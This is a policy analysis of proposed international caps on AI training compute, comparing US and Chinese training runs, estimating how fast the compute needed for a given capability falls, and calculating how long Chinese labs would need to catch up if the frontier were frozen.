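| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | None | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

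The loosest ceiling is a thousand times higher than the strictest, partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Given this uncertainty, Scher and colleagues choose a low ceiling, since they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

The next table compares known and estimated training runs by compute. The figure for *Kimi K2* is an estimate from its 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, using the standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token.

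| Model | Developer's country | Training compute (FLOP) | Ceilings it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | China | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | China | About 2 × 10²⁵, if trained on as much text as V4 Pro | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |
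| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |
| OpenAI's o1 | US | About 4 × 10²⁵, speculative | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | US | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |

Several of these numbers cover only pre-training, so the true totals are higher. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. That run used about 25 times as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out a year later and is the better model. Epoch suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. ByteDance may have done a larger run than Moonshot, and the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are missing because the companies don't disclose their training compute.

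### A ceiling below what Chinese labs have already done

A training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would make every model in the table illegal to train. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have much the same effect, though DeepSeek V4 Pro's pre-training would just fit under it. Kimi K3 would probably exceed it.

Under such a cap, chips would no longer limit the size of new Chinese models. At the middle of Denain and Wu's assumed ranges for chip rental prices and efficiency, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs a little over $2 million, which MiniMax could pay as easily as OpenAI. Differences between the two countries' new models would come from data and methods rather than from one side's ability to afford a run a hundred times larger.

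American companies would keep the models they had trained before the agreement, no matter how far their training compute exceeded the cap, but nobody could lawfully train another model above the cap from scratch. In the early years the American lead would consist of these existing models, and it would last until somebody could train an equally good one within the cap. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls.

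Existing models can also be used to train new ones. An American lab could have its best model write the training text for its next small one, and a Chinese lab could do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or with an American model if it could get access. Unless the cap also counted the compute used to generate that text, the side with the best existing models would have better training text for every new run.

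The limit on post-training decides whether labs could go on improving the models they have. Scher and colleagues' 10²³ FLOP sounds small, but it allows a good deal of imitation. Fine-tuning a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about

6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

which is below even the threshold for monitoring. About 160 billion tokens would fit under the ban, more than enough for a large distillation campaign. Reinforcement learning is harder to fit in. The difference between R1's total and V3's pre-training is several times 10²³, so R1's post-training alone would probably have broken the limit. How much Moonshot used to turn K3 into K3.1 Pro is unknown. Scher and colleagues' ban on research towards superintelligence could stop some of this work anyway.

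Low caps are also the easiest to break in secret. At DeepSeek's rate, a site with 10,000 H100s could do a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half days, and one with 1,000 would need five weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the larger site can usually be identified in satellite images by its cooling equipment, while the smaller one can have the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. Even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go unnoticed if a government deliberately hid it. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, a number that would take about six years to do a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

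### A ceiling between the two sides' largest runs

None of the four proposals caps total training compute between Kimi K3's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶, but Miotti and colleagues' limit on computing speed may do so in effect. It allows a cluster 10¹⁹ operations per second, or only about 10,000 H100s. Running at a third of its theoretical speed, as DeepSeek's chips did, such a cluster would do about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year and take almost ten years to reach the proposal's nominal ceiling of 10²⁷. If the speed limit applies to the clusters used for training, it would therefore restrict training well before the ceiling does.

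A ceiling of 10²⁶ would stop American companies from repeating their largest runs, but Chinese labs could still lawfully train a model with five times the compute of K3. The compute of the largest Chinese run in the table grew about sixfold in the 19 months from DeepSeek-V3 to K3. At that pace, a Chinese lab would reach the ceiling after another year and a half. A run at the ceiling would need about 39,000 H100s for three months. That is far more computing power than the November rule lets a Chinese lab rent abroad without a licence, but half of Horinger could supply it if Huawei's chips work as well for training as Nvidia's. The run would cost around $220 million, roughly what Z.ai spent on all its research and training in a year.

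This is the case people seem to have in mind when they say a pause would let China catch up, since the cap restricts only the leader. But American models already above the cap would stay in service unless the agreement also covered deployment. If the cap counted only new training from scratch, American labs could also keep improving their existing large models, as Moonshot did when it turned K3 into K3.1 Pro. They would start from base models trained with up to 25 times as much compute, and the frontier would keep moving.

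### A ceiling above both

A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP doesn't seem to bind any lab. The largest known American run, Grok 4, used half of that, and Chinese labs could make their largest run fifty times bigger. The race for chips would therefore go on, and export controls would matter as much as they do now. A run at the ceiling would cost over $2 billion, ten times Z.ai's yearly budget for research and training. It would occupy 390,000 H100s for three months, nearly five times as many as Horinger holds. If the largest Chinese run kept growing at the pace it did from V3 to K3, it would take more than three years to reach the ceiling.

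The ceiling may already bind the Americans. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, it would have passed 10²⁷ around the end of 2025. No company has said that it has trained a model this large, but none would have to disclose it. If some have, those models would presumably stay in use, as under the other ceilings, and the limit, which was meant to be above both sides' largest runs, would be above only the Chinese ones.

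Either way, a high fixed ceiling would eventually bind only the leader, because the leader would reach it first. China would benefit from that stage, but only after an open race for compute. Until then, much of the control under Aguirre's and Miotti's proposals would come from licensing, which starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and so would cover Kimi K3 as well as the American models.

### What a cap on each run leaves unequal

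A training cap doesn't limit how many models a company trains. With its 2024 budget for research and training, OpenAI could have paid for about 2,200 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Z.ai could have paid for about 100 and MiniMax for about 60. With more runs, a company can try far more data mixtures and designs at full size and keep the best result.

Denain and Wu's figures put final training runs at between a tenth and a quarter of spending on research and training. The rest pays for experiments, generated data and unreleased models. A training cap would affect almost none of these, because each is small. If the richer lab's experiments made its algorithms twice as efficient as the poorer lab's, the poorer lab would need twice the legal compute to match a model the richer lab trained at the cap.

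A follower might need fewer experiments if it can see what worked for the leader. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this and found little. MiniMax puts a larger share of its spending into final training runs than OpenAI does, but the difference disappears when its video model is excluded, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the shares measure spending rather than computing operations.

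A cap would also favor whoever has more chips if it counted each training run separately. A company could train ten specialist models, each just under the ceiling, and combine them into one, as DeepSeek did with its specialists for V4. The resulting model would have used nearly ten times the permitted compute.

Even if both countries had exactly the same model, American companies could also run it for many more customers, or let it work longer on each problem, which often gives better answers. In 2025, OpenAI ran finished models on the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H100s, about half its compute. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Moonshot had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted K3 at its launch.

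American labs could also set more copies to work on AI research. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. A training cap alone would not prevent this, because running a model isn't training. Scher and colleagues' ban on research would prevent it, and so would a limit on the total number of chips if it brought the two sides' totals closer together. If the cap only limited each training run, American labs would use their extra chips to find better methods for models of the permitted size. Chinese labs would then depend, as they do now, on how quickly those methods reached them.

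## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

How soon a lab could match the best American models under a low cap on training compute depends on how fast the compute needed falls. Published estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. Most cover years when the largest training runs were also growing, and a cap would stop that growth.

### Old capability for less, new capability for the same

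A lab that finds a way to halve the compute needed for a given result can train an equally good model at half the cost, or use the same amount of compute to train a better one. Researchers often quote one rate of progress for both, but the two rates can differ a lot.

Catch-up progress means reaching an existing capability with less compute. The catch-up efficiency rate is the factor by which the required compute falls each year. At a rate of 10, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today takes 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁴ in two. Release dates, test scores and compute figures are enough to measure catch-up progress. Frontier progress, which means getting new capability from the same compute, is hard to measure because it requires comparison with models that nobody built, such as a 2012 design trained on a 2026 budget.

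If the frontier were frozen, a follower would have a fixed target, so the catch-up rate is the relevant one. The frontier rate helps determine how long a training cap alone could keep the frontier from advancing.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. They found that 80–90% of the best models' performance came from training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods mattered much more for weaker models. The compute that major developers needed for a fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least sixfold a year. That score was low enough that a model had already passed it by January 2023, so the result applies more to small, cheap models than to matching the best.

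### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The standard estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and attributed to better methods the improvement that larger models and more training text could not explain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 study for its figure of two- to sixfold a year.

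The calculation assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any one time. Anson Ho, the lead author, calls this assumption clearly false in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. Ho also cites researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

The 2024 figure leaves out post-training and everything since 2023. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the lead author of its draft agreement, tried to fill that gap in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took scores on the Artificial Analysis index in steps of five points. For each step, Scher kept only the record-setters, meaning models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. A straight line through the logarithm of their compute, plotted against release date, then gives the yearly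 fall:

catch-up efficiency rate = 10^(orders of magnitude the line falls per year)

Between December 2024 and September 2025, five models set records for the least compute used to reach 30 points. The line through them falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly 17-fold. The median decline across all the lines is 16-fold a year, and an average using weights that Scher chose by judgement is almost 60-fold.

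Some of the lines are unreliable. At 45 points the compute appears to fall 30,000-fold a year, partly because the line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous training run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. Grok 3 was inefficient; methods did not improve that much in a week. Without Grok 3, the line still falls more than 3,000-fold a year. The line at 50 points has only two models and falls twofold. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also had a very large training run, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold.

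One pair of Alibaba models makes the high rates more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and scored higher. At that pace, the compute needed would fall roughly 40-fold a year.

Scher forecast that the compute needed for a given capability would fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. As a test, Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. One critic of the method expected a similar fall, of about 13-fold. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index so much that the best score in October 2026 was below DeepSeek's in 2025, so current scores can't show whether the prediction came true.

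Ho and colleagues, who developed the ECI, had also tried drawing lines through record-setting models and got a median reduction of about tenfold. They considered that method unreliable and preferred a statistical one, which gave sixfold. Scher points out that the statistical method depends on how capability rises with compute in just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
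|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical method | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, record-setters | Mostly pre-training | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher for MIRI, record-setters | Models of 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Wider still for single lines |
| Scher for MIRI, forecast | The year after December 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
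| Ho's review for Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Ho's tenfold is a best guess after reading the other estimates, and Ho admits that it might change with what was for breakfast.

### What the high rates include

Newer models do well on benchmarks partly because developers train towards them, and some models may have been trained on the questions. The index also gives a lot of weight to agentic tasks, which few developers trained for in 2023. Both factors make old models look weaker and overstate how well cheap new ones can replace them.

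Reasoning training adds a second distortion. Early reasoning models gained about as much on mathematics and science tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. A lab can switch to reasoning training only once, and the switch moves part of the compute from training to use. The small Qwen3 model above takes less compute to train than its predecessor but more to run, because it writes so much more before it answers. Scher doesn't think this matters much, since dangerous uses depend on whether a model can do the task at all. The extra compute for running the model matters more to a Chinese lab that is already short of chips for its customers.

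When a lab distils a large "teacher" model into a small one, the compute figures also count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an example from before the chatbot era, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text, which may help explain why Mertens and colleagues rate Microsoft about 60 times as compute-efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times.

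Scher deliberately includes distillation, because labs behind the frontier do learn from other labs' models. This is reasonable, but if the frontier were frozen, labs trying to match it would have no stronger model to learn from. In the past, the frontier had usually advanced by the time labs matched an old score with less compute, so they could learn from models stronger than the one they were matching.

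Most of the remaining gain may come from better data. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that changes in design could account for this, since the two networks are not that different, and thinks better training text explains most of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself have totalled less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The post's author admits to having no experience of training language models.

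The post checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73. The post roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or not quite twofold a year.

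Prices also suggest a cautious estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the price of a fixed capability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, but that after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the part due to algorithms is close to the older pre-training estimate. For a lab that wants to match a frontier model's overall capability, and not just its score on an index, a three- to tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed is easier to defend than a sixtyfold one.

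### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Even the lower rates might not hold under a cap, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small transformers and small LSTMs. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the usual design for language before the transformer. It processes text word by word and keeps a running memory.

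The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get down to a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to get down to 2.5. Loss here measures how badly a model predicts the next token, after subtracting the part that no model can remove.

The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. If C is the compute and the exponent β is larger than α, then:

LSTM: loss = a × C^(−α)

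Transformer: loss = b × C^(−β)

Setting the two losses equal shows how many times as much compute the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C:

ratio = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

Since β/α is greater than 1, the ratio keeps rising with C. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to a typical large run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, and get a 352-fold saving. Labs had also been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting this in 2022 saved another 3.7-fold at that scale. All the other improvements they considered came to 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these savings come to about 3,360-fold since 2012, but in a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP the total might be only 20-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the 2.6-fold alone amounts to about 9% a year.

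Much of what looked like a stream of new ideas may therefore have been labs using one old idea in ever larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues show how the choice of baseline can create this impression, using a series of growing mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays twice as high throughout, which means no progress. A cap on the size of runs would end the growth measured against LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues also list regulation among the things that could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

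The evidence has large gaps. The biggest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments did not test better data, post-training or reasoning, which probably explain much of the recent progress.

Larger training runs also cannot explain Scher's results, because the record-setting models in each line used less compute than the ones before them. The newer Qwen model did better than the older one with a tenth of the compute, so it gained nothing from the transformer's advantage at scale. Scale-dependence is thus a bigger problem for estimates of frontier progress than for the catch-up rate. Labs capped at 10²⁴ FLOP would also keep the compute savings they already have, since a run of that size is some 75 times larger than the 2023 run in the calculation. They would lose only the extra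 savings from still larger runs.

### Inventions that need little compute

Finding new methods takes much less compute than training a frontier model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they do the same calculations faster, which can be tested in a few training steps.

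Barnett found that limiting each project to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, would have prevented only about half of these discoveries. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The limits Barnett tested are also much tighter than a training cap. All the transformer experiments together used 1/250 of the compute at which the MIRI draft would start to monitor a single run.

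The count covers only published successes, so it misses failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and work that closed labs don't publish. It also gives a minor tweak the same weight as the transformer. The compute needed per innovation is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028, among those that need real training, will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and a compute limit at that level would start to hinder innovation.

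The transformer's history fits both the account that progress needs ever larger training runs and the account that it needs very little compute. Its inventors needed one machine, but most of its advantage over the LSTM appeared later, when labs trained much larger models. Under a limit on compute, researchers could still have invented the transformer, but they would have missed much of its benefit.

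It might also have left the benefit unnoticed, because small experiments don't reliably predict how methods perform in large runs. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods may do worse in small runs and better in large ones, so nobody would choose them based on small tests.

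Under a lasting cap, though, a method would only have to work at the permitted size, and labs could test it at that size, since runs under a low cap take little compute. Research might also change direction. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that scaling up may have led labs to find methods that are useful at large scale. A lab that expected its runs to stay the same size would look for different methods.

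Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which this would not help. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms can raise capability on their own until A reaches T. After that, they help only if compute also grows, so a cap on compute stops progress completely.

It is unclear which of these worlds is closer to the real one, and finding out would take experiments at far larger scales than those of Gundlach and colleagues. Good methods for a fixed size may be scarce, as the low figure of 2.6-fold suggests, or researchers may have had little reason to look for them. The recent gains from data and post-training make it unlikely that progress would stop completely. A training cap without other restrictions would probably lower the catch-up rate, but the compute needed for a given capability could still plausibly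 fall a few-fold a year for at least the first few years.

### What a ban on research would change

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a training cap has to fall with it to hold capability constant. At a threefold fall each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years. At tenfold, it would have to drop to 10¹⁹, which 16 H100s could do in half an hour, and the MIRI draft lets people keep that many unmonitored. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, therefore expects governments to need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

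The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban improvements to general-purpose training that significantly raise capability or greatly reduce the compute required. It would also ban work on training across scattered small sites and on more efficient AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

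Enforcement relies on the fact that few people can do this work. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would interview researchers and track their jobs, and some organisations would have American and Chinese auditors on site. Permitted medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so finding an unfamiliar method in one would itself be evidence of illegal research.

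Such a ban would not immediately reduce a follower's catch-up rate to zero. A Chinese lab could still gain by adopting approved methods it had not used before, until it ran out of them. How much it gained would depend on how much the leaders had disclosed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers catch up more slowly when the leaders keep their methods secret, but still catch up in the long run as long as the field shares some progress. Under an effective ban, there would be no new progress to share.

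Data may be the hardest part to police. A company that hires physicists to write better practice problems isn't obviously doing research on algorithms, and the draft's definition could be read to include or exclude such work. If Ho is right that data accounts for most of the gains, a ban that didn't cover it would leave most of the catch-up rate intact.

### When AI does the research

The compute needed for a given capability could fall faster if AI systems did some of the research. A better model would help find better algorithms, which would produce a better model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop would keep accelerating without more chips or researchers only if each extra point of capability on the ECI made research at least 15% more productive.

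Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since the company launched its programming agent in February 2025, which works out to 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point if the gain is spread evenly. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the effect of each additional point is growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The survey also came before the summer, when, according to Amodei, AI began to speed up the development of the next AI.

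A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research. In a freeze that left research legal, the leader would benefit more at first. At 9% per point, the average gap of 8 points that Epoch measured in early 2026 would make the leader's researchers about twice as productive as the follower's, even before counting its extra chips. The follower would also gain from its own models, and would gain more as they improved. Ho expects a shortage of compute to hold such research back, but gives about a 15% chance that efficiency rises 100,000-fold in a single year.

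This would also undermine a research ban that relies on interviews and job records. Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft left people free to use existing models because they were not obviously capable enough to advance the field much just by running. It is much harder to assume that about the models available at the end of 2026. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that restrictions on human researchers will be far less effective once AI can automate research. Governments would then have to monitor what models are used for, including on clusters much too small to train them.

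## How long it would take to reach a frontier that stands still

If the frontier were frozen, Chinese labs would have a fixed level to reach. They could reach it by training bigger models, or by waiting for better methods to shrink the necessary training run to a size they can manage. In practice they would do both at once, and we can calculate how long that would take with a short formula.

### The arithmetic of a fixed target

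Suppose that on the day of the freeze, matching the best American model would take R times as much compute as the follower's largest training run so far. Better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year, which is the catch-up efficiency rate. The follower also makes its largest run h times bigger each year. After t years it needs R ÷ gᵗ and can afford hᵗ, both counted in multiples of its original run. It draws level when the two are equal:

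hᵗ = R ÷ gᵗ, so t = ln R ÷ ln(g × h).

As a round figure, Epoch AI puts the leaders' compute at ten times that of Chinese labs. With R = 10, catching up takes the following number of years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Largest run stays the same (h = 1) | Doubles each year (h = 2) | Triples each year (h = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
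| 60-fold | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An error in R changes the estimated time less than one might expect. Tripling R adds one year if g is 3 and h is 1, and less than five months if g is 16 instead. This helps because nobody outside the American companies knows R. Epoch's tenfold figure compares spending on compute rather than training runs. Comparing known runs doesn't help much either, since Grok 4 took far more compute than Kimi K3 and is the weaker model. R should be based on the compute that today's best methods would need to match the best American model, including unreleased ones.

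The high values of g already include some of the benefit of distillation, so anyone who takes g = 16 and then adds that Chinese labs can also distil American models is counting the same help twice. It is cleaner to take a low g and treat distillation as a one-off saving that divides R by some number D:

t = ln(R ÷ D) ÷ ln(g × h).

Epoch tentatively guessed that distillation gives several-fold savings. If the saving is threefold (D = 3), with g = 3 and h = 1, catching up takes 1.1 years instead of 2.1.

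### Why the present lag is not the answer

Chinese labs have stayed roughly six to eight months behind the American frontier in general capability since early 2025. If American progress stopped and they kept improving at the same speed, they would catch up in six to eight months, because a follower with a steady lag of seven months reaches the leader's current level in seven months whether or not the leader moves on. But Chinese labs have kept up that speed while following a moving leader, and they might slow down if the leader stopped. At half the speed, closing a seven-month gap would take 14 months, and at a third of the speed it would take 21.

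If Chinese labs closed a tenfold gap in seven months, g × h must have been 10^(12/7), or about 52 a year. The largest known Chinese training runs have grown about threefold a year since DeepSeek-V3. With h at 3, g would have to be about 17, which is close to the median in MIRI's analysis. With g at a more cautious 3, g × h is only 9, which closes a 3.6-fold gap in seven months. Distillation could make up the difference, because cutting the compute needed by a factor of three would reduce a tenfold gap to 3.3.

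So the steady lag is consistent with two situations. Methods may be improving so fast for everybody that Chinese labs would progress almost as quickly without new American releases. Or methods may be improving slowly, with Chinese labs making much of their progress by learning from American models. In that case, the catch-up time depends on whether those models remain available and on how much a lab can still learn from a model that is only slightly better than its own.

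### How long followers took to match particular models

A model stays the same after its release, so the time followers took to match it is some evidence of how long a fixed target takes to reach. SemiAnalysis measured this for open-weight models in August 2026. It divided the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning, and agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. Within each era, it scaled the scores so that the best result on each benchmark was 100, then averaged them. The times in the table for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are calculated from the release dates.

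| Closed model | First open model to match it | Developer of the open model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Meta (US) | About 17 months |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (94.1 points against 95.5) | DeepSeek | About 7 months |
| o1-preview | R1-0528, an update of R1, May 2025 | DeepSeek | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, spring 2026 | Moonshot | 4.8 months |
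| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Z.ai | 6 months |

SemiAnalysis concludes that in each era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the earliest has little to do with China, since it involves Meta, an American company with plenty of chips. The starting gaps also differed. The best open model was 36 points behind at the start of the first era but only 12 points behind at the start of the reasoning era, because DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview.

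Benchmark scores probably also overstate the followers' abilities. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's average, but the firm's analysts prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software Anthropic has built around the model, and partly to the fact that developers often create practice tasks that closely resemble the public tests.

A bigger problem for forecasting is that the frontier kept moving while followers were matching these models. By the time DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI had released o3 and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the era of agents, Anthropic and OpenAI have released a new model every 51 days on average. Chinese labs could therefore learn from newer and better models already on sale while they matched an old one, but in a freeze they would have to match the newest model without a better one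 to learn from.

According to SemiAnalysis, the gap closes during each era and opens again when an American lab finds something new. A freeze would help the Chinese labs by preventing the next such jump and letting them concentrate on kinds of work they already know about. Still, the five to eight and a half months seen in the more recent cases look more like a minimum than a forecast of how long catching up would take.

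### The one-year estimate

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, but it does not explain how it reached that figure. It puts the present lead at four to eight months, so a year implies that Chinese labs would advance at between a third and two thirds of their present speed.

The formula gives a similar result from modest inputs. With R = 10, g = 3, h = 3 and no distillation, catching up takes 12.6 months. With a threefold saving from distillation, it takes 6.6 months, which is close to the present lag and to the six months Scher and colleagues expect. The inputs are round numbers, so the agreement proves little. But a year is a reasonable central guess for labs that keep building bigger models and can no longer learn much from American ones.

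A better estimate would require knowing how much of China's capability is its own. In a LessWrong post of 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, say that what matters for a slowdown is the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down, and divide Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The American-derived part comes from:

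- smuggled chips
- distillation
- purchased practice environments for reinforcement learning
- espionage and researchers returning from the United States
- the help Chinese developers get from using American models in their work.

They think distillation deserves the most attention, because its effect is plausibly large and it is comparatively easy to do something about.

Chinese labs would keep much of what they get from America after a halt. Smuggled chips would keep working. Companies that sell practice environments might look harder for Chinese customers if American labs were training less. Claude and GPT could still write code for Chinese engineers who had access to them. Chinese labs would lose only the new models and methods that American labs would otherwise have produced.

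That loss is less serious than it sounds if the goal is to reach a fixed level. American labs already have the knowledge needed to build today's best American model. Chinese labs would have to obtain or rediscover that knowledge, but they wouldn't need anything the Americans hadn't already invented. The dependence that *America First* describes is therefore a better reason to doubt that Chinese labs would quickly move beyond the frozen level than to doubt that they would reach it.

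Theft could shorten the wait a great deal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. The AI Futures Project also thinks American companies are far from secure against attack by a state. A stolen model would be worth more during a freeze because it would remain one of the best in the world for as long as the agreement held, instead of going out of date within months as it does now.

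### From an American halt to a joint cap

The one-year estimate and the LessWrong post both concern a slowdown in the United States that does not apply to China. A joint agreement would bind Chinese labs too, and its effect on the estimate would depend on what it limits.

A joint cap on capability changes the estimate least. Until they reached the ceiling, Chinese labs could train, experiment and buy chips as freely as under an American halt, so a year or somewhat more is still a fair estimate. They would then have to stop rather than move ahead. Lifland (2026) thinks that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risks from AI very small (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If catching up takes one or two years, Chinese and American labs would have equally capable models for most of an agreement that long.

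Under a cap on training compute, the size of Chinese labs' largest possible training run depends on the cap as well as on their chips. Suppose matching the best American model would take ten times as much compute as Kimi K3, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how long Chinese labs would need to train an equally good model from scratch within the cap, if research stayed legal.

| Ceiling | Years if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Years if it falls 10-fold a year |
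|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, with Chinese runs tripling each year | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The two lower ceilings would hold American labs back for as long as Chinese ones, since new American models could be no larger. Once the compute needed to match the old frontier had fallen to the ceiling, labs in both countries could match it, and soon afterwards pass it. A low training cap would therefore stop freezing the frontier at about the time Chinese labs caught up with the old American models.

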